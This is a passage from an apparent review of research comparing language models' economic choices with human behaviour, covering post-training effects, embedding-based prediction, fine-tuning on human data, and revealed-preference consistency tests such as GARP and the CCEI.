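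The first round of the long games is a further test, because the players have no history yet. Post-trained models beat base models there by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, they lost by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Of these first-round leads, only the one in bargaining is statistically significant. For the other two games, it is safer to conclude that the base models' advantage disappears in the first round than that it reverses.

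Another, simpler possibility is that post-training weakens a model's ability to continue text in the way it has been going, without pulling the model towards any norm. Base models are trained only to continue text, and later in a game the prompt shows how this particular person and their opponent have behaved so far. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play is responsible.

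### Doubts about the reversal

The paper's figures for one-shot games seem to conflict. Its appendix lists each model's correlation with human choices in these games, and every one lies between −0.13 and 0.16. The 0.3 filter would have removed every pair, yet the main text reports 71 valid pairs. Correlations near zero would also be surprising if both the models and people follow the equilibrium moderately well. The two sets of figures probably come from different calculations, and the 4.1 to 1 result is hard to rely on without knowing which is right.

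*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) found that the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 made almost identical choices in one-shot games. The study had four models play all 144 possible games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes without ties. It compared only one pair of base and post-trained models, and the models were choosing for themselves rather than predicting people's choices, but the result suggests that the reversal doesn't always occur.

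The lottery result is more solid but doesn't fit the explanation very well. The lotteries came from TextualChoices-1K, which gives no numbers for calculating a rational choice, so it is unclear what norm the post-trained models could have been following.

Better comprehension seems a more likely reason. Post-training raised the correlation on lotteries from 0.13 to 0.74 for Yi-1.5-34B and from 0.05 to 0.67 for Mistral-Nemo. Gains that large look like the result of a model learning to answer the question at all. The Qwen models, many of which already scored above 0.7 before post-training, mostly got slightly worse after it. Among Qwen pairs in the appendix with at least one correlation of 0.3 or higher, the base model scored higher in 19 and the post-trained model in 7, with 3 ties.

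### A larger test with another measure

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a much wider range of behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, covering memory, language and reasoning as well as decisions. They compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. The base version predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison, and post-training reduced the average match in every domain.

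The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But the gap between base and trained models grew with each Qwen generation, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

This can be consistent with the post-trained models' success on lotteries because the two results use different measures. Binz and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood, which is −ln(p) for a response to which the model gave probability p, so lower is better. If a person picks an option that the model gave a 40% chance, the penalty is 0.92. If the model gave it a 1% chance, the penalty is 4.61. A correlation has no such penalty for confident mistakes, so a post-trained model can rank lotteries better than its base version and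 still have a worse log-likelihood. The transcripts also include each participant's earlier responses, so most of the predictions are more like those for later rounds of a game than for a one-shot choice.

Binz and colleagues checked whether overconfidence was the only problem. If it were, post-training would leave each model's most likely answer unchanged, and that answer would match people's choices as often as before. It matched less often, so post-training also changed which answers were most likely.

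### Preferences and beliefs

To study models' own choices, Bini and colleagues, in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models 16 well-known questions from psychology, 100 times each. Six questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten concern beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely.

The models date from 2022 to 2024, and all are post-trained. Each company contributed a large model, a smaller one and an older one:

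| Company | Large | Smaller | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |

Bini and colleagues sorted answers into rational, human-like (irrational in the usual human way) and other. For example, one preference question has two parts. In the first, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both parts, but most people take the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues classed that pattern as human-like, taking the sure option both times as rational,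 and taking the gamble both times as "other". The last label is debatable, because someone who enjoys risk would consistently choose the gamble.

On preference questions, the large newer models gave human-like answers 27 percentage points more often than the older ones, and rational answers 23 points less often. On belief questions, they gave rational answers 41 points more often and human-like answers 33 points less often. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same directions, but the increase in human-like answers to preference questions was not statistically significant.

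The contrast between preference and belief questions is clearest for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of its answers were human-like on five of the six preference questions and rational on all ten belief questions. Its human-likeness score across all 16 questions would be 31%, but that figure mainly reflects how many questions of each kind the researchers included. A correlation over a mixed set of problems also depends on the mix, so researchers should report preferences and beliefs separately.

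The division has exceptions too. Bini and colleagues also showed some of the models a chart of a random series and asked for forecasts. People typically expect a high value to be followed by more high values, even when past values don't affect future ones. The large models mostly avoided this mistake when forecasting one step ahead, but made it at five steps ahead.

These answers also show little of the variety found among people. For the four large models, all 100 answers fell into the same category in about four-fifths of the cases. A model that always gives the majority's answer counts as fully human-like by this measure, even if a third of people would have answered differently.

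Bini and colleagues conjecture that preferences became more human-like because newer models had more training on human feedback. This is doubtful because that kind of training reduced the match with people in most comparisons of base and post-trained models. Familiarity with the questions could be another cause. Larger and newer models have probably learned more of what psychologists have written about these biases, and for belief questions those texts also explain the right answer.

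One of the study's experiments fits this idea, because a description of human biases apparently made the models more likely to show them. The researchers gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. Compared with a simple instruction to act as a rational investor, this prompt reduced rational answers by 29 percentage points and raised human-like answers by about 20, although the increase was only marginally significant.

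### Predicting people from a model's representations

A model can help predict people's choices even if it doesn't choose as they do. A regression can predict those choices from the model's embeddings, which are its internal representations. Fitting the regression to human data determines how much weight each part of the embeddings gets, and the model's own answer isn't used.

Zhu and colleagues used this method with Arithmetic-GPT, their small model trained only on sums, to test whether practice in calculating expected values could account for human-like choices. They trained some versions on probabilities and amounts that appeared about as often as they do in English text and bank records, and others on numbers drawn evenly from the whole range. In further versions, they corrupted the answers to the sums. The table shows how much of the variation in human choices a regression could explain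 for each version, with Meta's Llama-3-70B for comparison. The gambles are the choices13k problems without feedback, and the delayed payments come from the larger of two datasets.

| Source of the prediction | Gambles | Delayed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 70.8% | 95.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly drawn numbers | 69.3% | 96.1% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers, corrupted answers | 61.4% | 80.1% |
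| Arithmetic-GPT before any training | 21.0% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3-70B, representations | 66.2% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, its own answers | 14.2% | 3.0% |

The last two rows come from the same model and the same problems. Llama-3-70B's own choices between earlier and later payments were almost uncorrelated with people's, but a regression fitted to thousands of human answers predicted people's choices very well from the model's representations. Using the model as a simulated subject would therefore have given poor results. For gambles, the correlation with people's choices was 0.38 for the model's own choices and 0.81 for the regression. Only the first figure is evidence about how the model chooses.

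Even the untrained network, whose connections are random, explained about a fifth of the variation. It contained no information about money or probability, but its representations still differed from one problem to the next, and the regression could use those differences. All the regression figures are somewhat too high, because the fitting and testing used the same problems.

Zhu and colleagues found that the version trained on realistic numbers represented probabilities, amounts and delays with distortions that resemble prospect theory and human impatience. The version trained on evenly drawn numbers had fewer of these distortions but predicted people almost equally well. So although the distortions might explain why the first version predicts people so well, the regression seems able to produce most of the human pattern by itself.

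Ferraz and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model represents and what it does. They could decode from the internal activity of all four models which action the payoffs favoured. But only the post-trained version of Qwen2.5 was reliably more likely to choose the action that theory recommends when this internal signal was stronger, after allowing for the payoffs themselves. The increase was about five percentage points per standard deviation of the signal. The base version made nearly the same choices but showed no such link. Two models can therefore correlate equally well with people and still arrive at their choices differently.

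### Training on human choices

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, can teach the model to answer as people do. Marantz and Plonsky fine-tuned GPT-4o on up to 900 of the problems in TextualChoices-1K and kept 100 for testing. Its mean squared error fell from 0.0121 to 0.0110 when they added about a thousand numerical gambles to the training data.

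A regression fitted to representations from a separate OpenAI model had an error of 0.0138. It did as well as the fine-tuned model on problems that divided people, and worse only on those where more than 80% chose the same option. That difference is uncertain because the test included only 29 such problems.

For gambles described in numbers, a hybrid of machine learning and BEAST had a slightly lower error (0.0094) than GPT-4o fine-tuned on human choices (0.0104). The test had only 104 problems, so the two are probably about equally good.

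Models built to simulate economic decisions have also come closer to people in games. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compares such "decision models" with general language models in seven games, measuring how far a model's choices would have to shift, on average, to reproduce the human distribution. In most comparisons, this distance was smaller for the decision model by 5% to 20% of the range of possible choices.

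To show that a fine-tuned model has learned something general about people, a test must use problems of a different type from those it was trained on. The best evidence on this question comes from Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that Centaur's developers trained it on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, and only to predict the participants' responses, not the surrounding text. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data, its match with people improved by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). That gain is about twice the average loss from ordinary post-training, so further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like if the model is trained to predict human behaviour.

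## Testing whether a model's choices are consistent with each other

A consistency test needs only the model's own choices, unlike the comparisons so far, which all needed human answers. Economists developed the main tests to study shoppers, whose preferences nobody can observe directly, and they work for language models with little change. The researcher gives the model a budget and some prices, records what it buys, then changes the prices and asks again.

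### From one purchase to GARP

Suppose an agent has 10 to spend on two goods that cost 1 and 2 per unit, and it buys two units of the first and four of the second, written (2, 4). This costs 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, while (4, 2) would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. If the agent buys what it likes best, it must like (2, 4) at least as much as (4, 2). If it also likes having more of the goods, it must strictly prefer (2, 4), because it could have bought (4, 2) and spent the remaining 2 on more of either good. Economists call this a revealed preference.

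The prices then change to 2 and 1, and the agent buys (4, 2).

| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| 2 and 1 | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

The first purchase reveals a strict preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), and the second reveals the opposite. No stable ranking of the bundles can explain both purchases. The agent also bought more of whichever good cost more, which is more obviously odd.

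Some contradictions appear only across three or more purchases. Suppose an agent with 10 to spend on each purchase buys one apple when apples cost 10, bananas 9 and cherries 15. It later buys one banana when bananas cost 10, cherries 9 and apples 15, and then one cherry when cherries cost 10, apples 9 and bananas 15. Its purchases reveal that it prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. These preferences form a cycle even though no two of the purchases contradict each other.

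The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all such cycles. Let x_t be the bundle that the agent buys in choice t, and let p_t be the prices in that choice, so the bundle costs p_t·x_t. If the agent could have afforded another bundle x_s at those prices (p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t), choice t directly reveals that x_t is at least as good as x_s. GARP requires that whenever a chain of these comparisons leads from x_t to x_s, x_t was not cheaper than x_s at p_s, the prices when the agent bought x_s. GARP still allows an agent to be indifferent between two bundles and buy either.

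### What Afriat's theorem guarantees

Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with the quantity of each good will satisfy GARP, since a chain of improvements can't lead back to where it started. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse. If a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP, a single utility function of this kind gives every purchase at least as much utility as anything else the agent could have afforded.

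The theorem also guarantees that at least one such function is continuous, increasing in every good and concave, which roughly means that the agent likes mixtures at least as much as extremes. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls this remarkable, because GARP follows from the much weaker assumption that every bundle has another nearby that the agent would like better. Budget choices therefore can't show that an agent has a utility function without these properties.

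Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives the version of the theorem that a computer can check. The choices satisfy GARP if and only if there are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of choices,

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t)

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle from choice t, and λ_t is roughly the value of an extra unit of money in that choice. For the two purchases in the table, the inequalities are u_2 − u_1 ≤ −2λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

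### Deriving a CCEI of 0.8

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one inconsistent choice in 25 is enough to fail it. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the failure is. It ignores close comparisons, so for a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost no more than e times what the agent spent. The CCEI is the highest e at which the remaining comparisons contain no contradiction.

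*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) defines relaxed comparisons for weak and strict preference. A purchase is at least as good as another bundle if e × (amount spent) is at least the other bundle's cost, and strictly better if e × (amount spent) is more than that cost. In the worked example, the agent spent 10 each time and the bundle it rejected cost 8, so the result depends on whether 10e is above 8.

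| e | 10e | What each purchase reveals about the rejected bundle | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Strictly worse | Yes |
| 0.9 | 9 | Strictly worse | Yes |
| 0.8 | 8 | No better | No |
| 0.7 | 7 | Nothing | No |

For every e above 0.8, the choices imply that each bundle is strictly better than the other. At exactly 0.8, they imply only that each is at least as good as the other, so the agent could be indifferent. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. With many purchases, a computer finds the CCEI by trying a value of e and checking for contradictions. It then tries a lower value if it finds any and a higher one if it doesn't, and repeats this until the range is narrow enough. For the agent buying fruit, the CCEI is 0.9.

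### What the number means

Researchers often interpret a CCEI of 0.8 as the agent wasting 20% of its budget. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that money is wasted only if the agent could have achieved some goal for less, and no utility function fits these choices. In the worked example, the agent could have saved 20% by buying the same two bundles at each other's prices, for 16 instead of 20. But Echenique gives another pair of purchases with a CCEI of 0.8 where the same swap would save 35%. In his example, the rejected bundles cost 50% and 80% of what the agent spent. Ignoring the 80% comparison is enough to break the cycle, so the larger mistake, at 50%, doesn't affect the score.

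*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives a more careful interpretation. If an agent's CCEI is 0.8, then under some utility function the agent could not have saved materially more than 20% on any single purchase while reaching the same utility. But under every well-behaved utility function, the agent could have saved about 20% on at least one purchase.

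The CCEI doesn't measure how often an agent is inconsistent. Echenique describes two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have the same two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between the two. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. A language model that was inconsistent once could get the same score as one that was constantly inconsistent. The Houtman-Maks index, which is based on how many choices would have to be dropped to make the rest consistent, distinguishes these cases better.

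A CCEI of 1 doesn't guarantee that the choices satisfy GARP either. Suppose an agent buys (4, 2) when both goods cost 1, so (2, 4) costs the same. It then buys (2, 4) at prices of 1 and 2, even though (4, 2) is cheaper. This violates GARP, but any e below 1 removes the first comparison, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that this problem has zero probability if the researcher draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the agent always spends its whole budget. It is more likely when prices are round numbers.

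### Could a random chooser pass?

A high consistency score means little if random choices would usually earn one. Suppose an agent with 10 to spend chooses a random point on each of the two budget lines in the worked example. Its choices contradict each other only if the first purchase includes fewer than 3⅓ units of the first good and the second includes fewer than 3⅓ units of the second good. Each of these has a probability of 1/3, so the random agent passes the test eight times out of nine.

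With 25 choices there are 300 pairs, so a random agent has many more chances to contradict itself. The budget lines also have to cross. If the researcher raises the budget but keeps the price ratio the same, the lines never cross and every agent that spends all its money passes.

Researchers usually check the power of a test by simulating random choosers on the same budgets. If most of them violate GARP, the test can at least distinguish a consistent agent from a random one. This is a low standard, because some very simple rules also satisfy GARP. An agent that spends everything on the first good, whatever the prices, has a CCEI of 1.

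Stricter versions of the index can detect some of these rules. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes how to calculate CCEI-type scores for narrower theories, such as expected utility, and for the requirement that an agent never choose a gamble when a plainly better one is within its budget. Suppose two accounts are equally likely to pay out, and the second gives twice as much per point. An agent that puts everything in the first account satisfies GARP but fails the stricter test, because putting everything in the second would double the prize at the same odds.

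### GPT-3.5 and human subjects

The best-known test of this kind on a language model, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods with varying prices. They used four pairs of goods: two risky assets; a payment today and one a month later; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The model made 25 decisions for each pair, and the researchers repeated each set 100 times, for 10,000 decisions in all. They also recruited 347 Americans and split them between this design and two variants of it.

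| Domain | GPT-3.5's average CCEI | People's average CCEI | GPT-3.5 runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 95 of 100 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 89 of 100 |
| Sharing | 0.997 | 0.967 | 81 of 100 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 92 of 100 |

The model was more consistent than people in every domain, and its scores were well above the average of 0.918 in earlier human studies. Of the simulated random choosers, 99.9% violated GARP, so random answers can't explain the result. But the model's scores fell sharply when the researchers worded the prices differently or offered a list of options.

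To check that GPT-3.5 wasn't making the same allocation every time, Chen and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the relative prices of the two goods and the relative amounts bought, for each run of the model and each human subject. The correlation should be negative for a sensible buyer, who buys less of a good when its price rises. The averages were between −0.95 and −0.99 for GPT-3.5 and between −0.67 and −0.83 for people.

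This rules out an agent that always buys the same bundle or chooses at random, but not one that follows a simple formula. An agent that always spent half its points on each good, whatever the goods were, would have a correlation of −1 and a CCEI of 1.

The team's preference estimates suggest that GPT-3.5 may have been doing something similar. They fitted a utility function with two parameters, a weight and a curvature. The weight measures how much the agent favours the better outcome, the earlier payment, its own money or the meat, with 0.5 meaning no favouritism. The curvature measures how readily the agent switches to the cheaper good. A curvature of 1 means it treats the two goods as perfect substitutes, and lower values mean it divides more evenly between them.

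| Domain | Weight, people | Weight, GPT-3.5 | Curvature, people | Curvature, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.618 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
| Time | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| Sharing | 0.735 | 0.512 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Food | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.386 | 0.491 |

People's preferences depended on the goods. They favoured themselves over a stranger, but treated money today and money in a month as nearly interchangeable, so they put most of it on whichever date paid more. GPT-3.5's parameters were nearly the same in all four domains. It seems to have used one rule to divide points between two options based on their prices, largely regardless of whether the points bought tomatoes or income for a stranger. Chen and colleagues understate this contrast when they describe its preferences as only slightly different from people's.

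The estimates also varied much less between runs of the model than between people. This is partly because the researchers set the temperature to zero. At higher temperatures, the model's curvature estimates varied more, while its CCEI stayed about the same. Also, running one model 100 times is more like testing one person 100 times than testing 100 different people.

### Four models in 2025

Wang and colleagues gave the risk and sharing tasks to four newer models, each at its default temperature. The human figures in the table are the averages from Chen and colleagues' experiment, which Wang and colleagues used as their reference.

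| | CCEI, risk | CCEI, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People | 0.980 | 0.967 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more consistent than people in both the risk and sharing tasks, and Qwen was more consistent than people in the sharing task. Llama was less consistent than people in the risk task. All four models were more consistent than simulated random choosers.

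Wang and colleagues compared Llama with the most consistent group of people in the human experiments they cite. Average scores for comparable risk tasks in those experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980, so whether Llama is less consistent than people depends on the group used for comparison. Llama and Qwen are also small models, so their scores are a poor guide to how larger models would score.

Wang and colleagues also ran a kind of Turing test. They repeatedly drew one CCEI from a model's runs and one from the human subjects, then judged which was more likely to be human. All four models passed, meaning that the model's score was judged at least as likely to be human in over half of the comparisons. This shows only that the scores are similar, since two agents can both have a CCEI of 1 even if one keeps all the money and the other gives it all away.

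### Testing the axioms directly

Other tests use simple choices between options instead of budgets. Tak and colleagues published a benchmark in January 2026 that tests four axioms. If an agent's choices between gambles satisfy all four, those choices fit expected utility theory.

| Axiom | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Give the same definite answer when the two options change places |
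| Transitivity | Avoid cycles in choices among three options |
| Continuity | Switch only once between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% |
| Independence | Keep the same preference between two options after both are mixed with the same third option |

Models that reasoned before answering chose consistently more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues conclude that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded". That claim is too general, because GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent on budget tasks without a reasoning mode. Consistency on one kind of task evidently doesn't guarantee consistency on another.

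The tests of continuity and independence may also be easier than they sound. The researchers told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so it could pass by calculating expected values. In their example for independence, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The $30 option is plainly better, so almost anyone would pass. Kahneman and Tversky's problems about Israeli pounds are a harder test of the same axiom, and more than half of their respondents failed it.

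*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found similarly mixed results in 12 models that answered without reasoning. The models chose between investments with different returns and risks. All 12 always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their choices were transitive in 86% to 100% of the relevant cases. They did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same after the researcher adds an option C worse than both.

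Scores on this index ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. A score of 0.12 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, but if the odds fall from 300:1 to 20:1, the model still nearly always makes the same choice. The models' rankings were fairly stable, and mainly the strength of their preferences changed.

Constant odds are also a stricter requirement than rational choice. A model could switch between several stable rankings, for instance ranking watches by price in 70% of its answers and by battery life in the rest. Each answer would be consistent with one of the rankings, but the odds of the model choosing one watch over another could change when the menu does. However, adding a watch to the menu could never make the model more likely to choose one already on it.

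Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, tested whether any mixture of stable rankings could explain the choices of two current models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model chose from 8,807 menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. It answered every menu 2,000 times, with the watches in random order.

No mixture of rankings could explain either model's choices, so newer models are not perfectly consistent choosers, even when the order of the options can't be the reason. The distance between the model's choice rates and the nearest rates a mixture could produce was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. These distances are hard to interpret on their own, but the difference between them was significant at the 10% level. With more than 17 million answers from each model, the test could detect very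 small inconsistencies, so failing it doesn't by itself show that the models would make bad shopping agents.

### Evaluating models without labelled answers

Most tests of language models require somebody to supply the correct answers. Andrews argues that consistency tests can evaluate models without them. A researcher can generate thousands of budgets, collect the model's choices, and use 1 − CCEI as a penalty. Training could also include this penalty, so the model learns to be more consistent without anyone specifying what it should prefer.

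Many benchmarks check for a few well-known biases, and a model that passes could still be inconsistent in some other way. Testing budget choices against GARP doesn't have this limitation. By Afriat's theorem, if a model's choices satisfy GARP, some utility function explains all of them, so no further test of the same choices could show that they are inconsistent with maximising utility.

Andrews proposes a similar test for beliefs. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 60%. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets would cost it $1.20 and are certain to be worth only $1. The largest guaranteed loss, relative to the size of the bets, measures how inconsistent the probabilities are. It is zero only if they obey the laws of probability, and the researcher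 can calculate it without knowing whether it rained.

A third test checks beliefs and preferences together, by finding whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain a series of investments. Andrews knows of no published study that has run this test on a language model. He also suggests using more than two goods, because researchers can collect far more choices from a model than from a person, and larger problems give the model more opportunities to be inconsistent.

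### Which preferences lie behind consistent choices

If a model's choices violate GARP, no single stable utility function that values more of each good can explain them. The cause could be a misread price, random variation between answers or a real change in preferences, and we can't tell which from the violation alone. If the model has to pick from a short list of bundles, as in one of Chen and colleagues' variants, it can violate GARP even when it maximises utility, because the list may offer nothing to buy with leftover money.

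Passing the test shows that the choices could have come from some utility function. It doesn't show that the model calculates utilities, or that its next choice will be consistent with the earlier ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats such tests as diagnostics of a trained system rather than evidence that it has a stable utility function, because the results depend on the prompt, the model and the kind of decision.

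Consistency tests cannot identify which preferences a model has. Many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices, and agents with opposite preferences can both be consistent. Andrews warns that a model could satisfy every axiom while pursuing terrible goals. To learn what a model prefers, a researcher has to examine the choices themselves, usually by assuming a form for the utility function and estimating its parameters.

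*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* did this for its 12 models. All of them were averse to risk, but the most cautious was nearly four times as averse as the least cautious. The researchers then fine-tuned one model, Llama-3.1-8B, towards two targets, one almost indifferent to risk and the other clearly averse to it. The model's choices closely matched the target each time. Each target was a well-defined utility function, so a perfectly consistent model could have either attitude to risk.

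## When a model is consistent but not human-like, and the reverse

A model can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with people about everything, or contradict itself while agreeing with them about everything. A few hypothetical agents are enough to prove that both are possible.

### Consistent agents that differ from people

Suppose people have 40 to spend on two goods and maximise √x₁ + √x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities they buy. They then spend more on the cheaper good. One agent with the same budget always buys equal quantities of both goods, as if they were left and right shoes. Another spends everything on the first good, whatever the prices.

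| Prices | People's spending on the first good | Equal-quantities agent | One-good agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 2 and 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 and 1 | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The people and both agents have a CCEI of 1, because stable preferences explain all their purchases. But the equal-quantities agent has a rho of −1 with the people. The one-good agent's budget share never varies, so all its ranks are tied and rho is undefined.

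Ranking units bought instead of budget shares gives a very different result. The one-good agent buys 40, 20 and 10 units of the first good, and people buy 32, 10 and 2, so its rho is 1. This only reflects that a fixed sum buys more of a good when its price is lower. Budget shares remove this effect, so they are the better choice here.

If the goods are equally likely payouts, the one-good agent will also choose plainly worse gambles, and only the stricter versions of the CCEI detect these choices. *Ever since Allais* says the principle of avoiding such choices is so widely accepted that theorists have modified their theories to satisfy it. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory corrected the 1979 version to rule them out. The agent passes GARP perfectly, but its choices conflict even with prospect theory, which was designed to describe human error.

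### Copying a majority of consistent people

A group's majority choices can be inconsistent even if every member is consistent. Suppose A, B and C are gambles ordered from safest to riskiest. One person ranks them ABC, another BCA and a third CAB.

| Pair | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Share choosing the safer gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | 2/3 |
| B or C | B | B | C | 2/3 |
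| A or C | A | C | C | 1/3 |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which social scientists call Condorcet's paradox. A model that always chooses with the majority takes the safer gamble in the first two pairs and the riskier one in the third. Its rho with the group is 1, but its choices form a cycle.

A cycle can make an agent lose money when it trades, a problem economists call a money pump. If the model owns A, it will pay a little to exchange A for C, then pay again to exchange C for B, and again to exchange B for A. It ends up with A again and less money.

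A model can match the group's shares exactly and still give cyclic answers. Suppose it answers each question in a separate conversation and picks the safer gamble with probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The chance that its three answers form the majority's cycle is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance of the opposite cycle is 1/27. A third of its sets of answers are therefore cyclic, although none of the three people would give such a set.

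Majority cycles seem to be rare in practice. Three people who ranked three options at random would produce a cycle only 1 time in 18. The example shows that similarity and consistency can conflict, but not how often they do.

### A study that measured both

*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, measures similarity and consistency on the same models. Six of its 20 models are intermediate training stages of the Olmo 3 family, which leaves 14 finished models. All the questions come from three pairs of gambles.

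| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

The researchers also wrote a version of each pair with losses, and presented the options in both orders. In some versions they replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They varied whether the model had to explain its choice. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times. For comparison, 360 Americans answered six questions each.

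The leading models formed two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with an agent that always maximises expected payoff, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5 with it. None of the models had a correlation above 0.42 with human subjects, and the reasoning models resembled people less than the conversational ones did. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

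These figures are Pearson correlations, so they aren't directly comparable with a rho from another study. They are also limited by how closely people follow expected value, because people's correlation with the maximiser was only 0.14. If a model has a correlation of r with the maximiser, its correlation with people can be at most

0.14r + √[(1 − r²)(1 − 0.14²)]

A model that copies the maximiser exactly must have a correlation of 0.14 with people. The highest possible correlation with people rises to 0.63 for a model whose correlation with the maximiser is 0.86, and to 0.93 for one whose correlation with it is 0.5. The conversational models mostly did not resemble people, although their correlations with the maximiser would have allowed it.

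The 0.14 correlation is weak evidence about risky choice in general. Ge and colleagues think it is low because their gambles emphasise human departures from expected value. On the much larger choices13k collection, Liu and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.48 between people's choices and the expected-value rule. In pairs 1 and 3, the two options also have almost equal expected values, so people have little reason to prefer the higher one, but the maximiser still picks it every time.

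Noise in the human data probably lowered the correlations too. If the 2,160 human answers were divided evenly among the 108 versions of the questions (not counting requests for explanations), each version got about 20. Sampling noise would then give the share of people choosing an option a standard deviation of up to 0.11. For the gambles with stated odds, a fitted version of prospect theory predicted these shares with a correlation of 0.79 and a squared error of 0.004, which implies that their actual standard deviation was at most about 0.10. Much of the variation in these shares could therefore be noise, and even a perfect model's correlation with them might be well below 1.

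Replacing the stated odds with past payoffs made every leading model more like people and less like the maximiser, and the effect was very large for the conversational models. The same change moved people towards the maximiser. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the maximiser, while asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed some of that shift.

Larger models tended to be closer than smaller ones to both people and the maximiser, so greater similarity to one did not always mean less similarity to the other. Among the open models, training in mathematical reasoning made the biggest difference. For instance, it moved Qwen2.5-7B from the conversational group to the reasoning group and made it somewhat less like people.

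### Order and frame consistency

Ge and colleagues also measured whether choices changed with the order of the options and with the switch from gains to losses. Let p be the share choosing option A. Their two scores are

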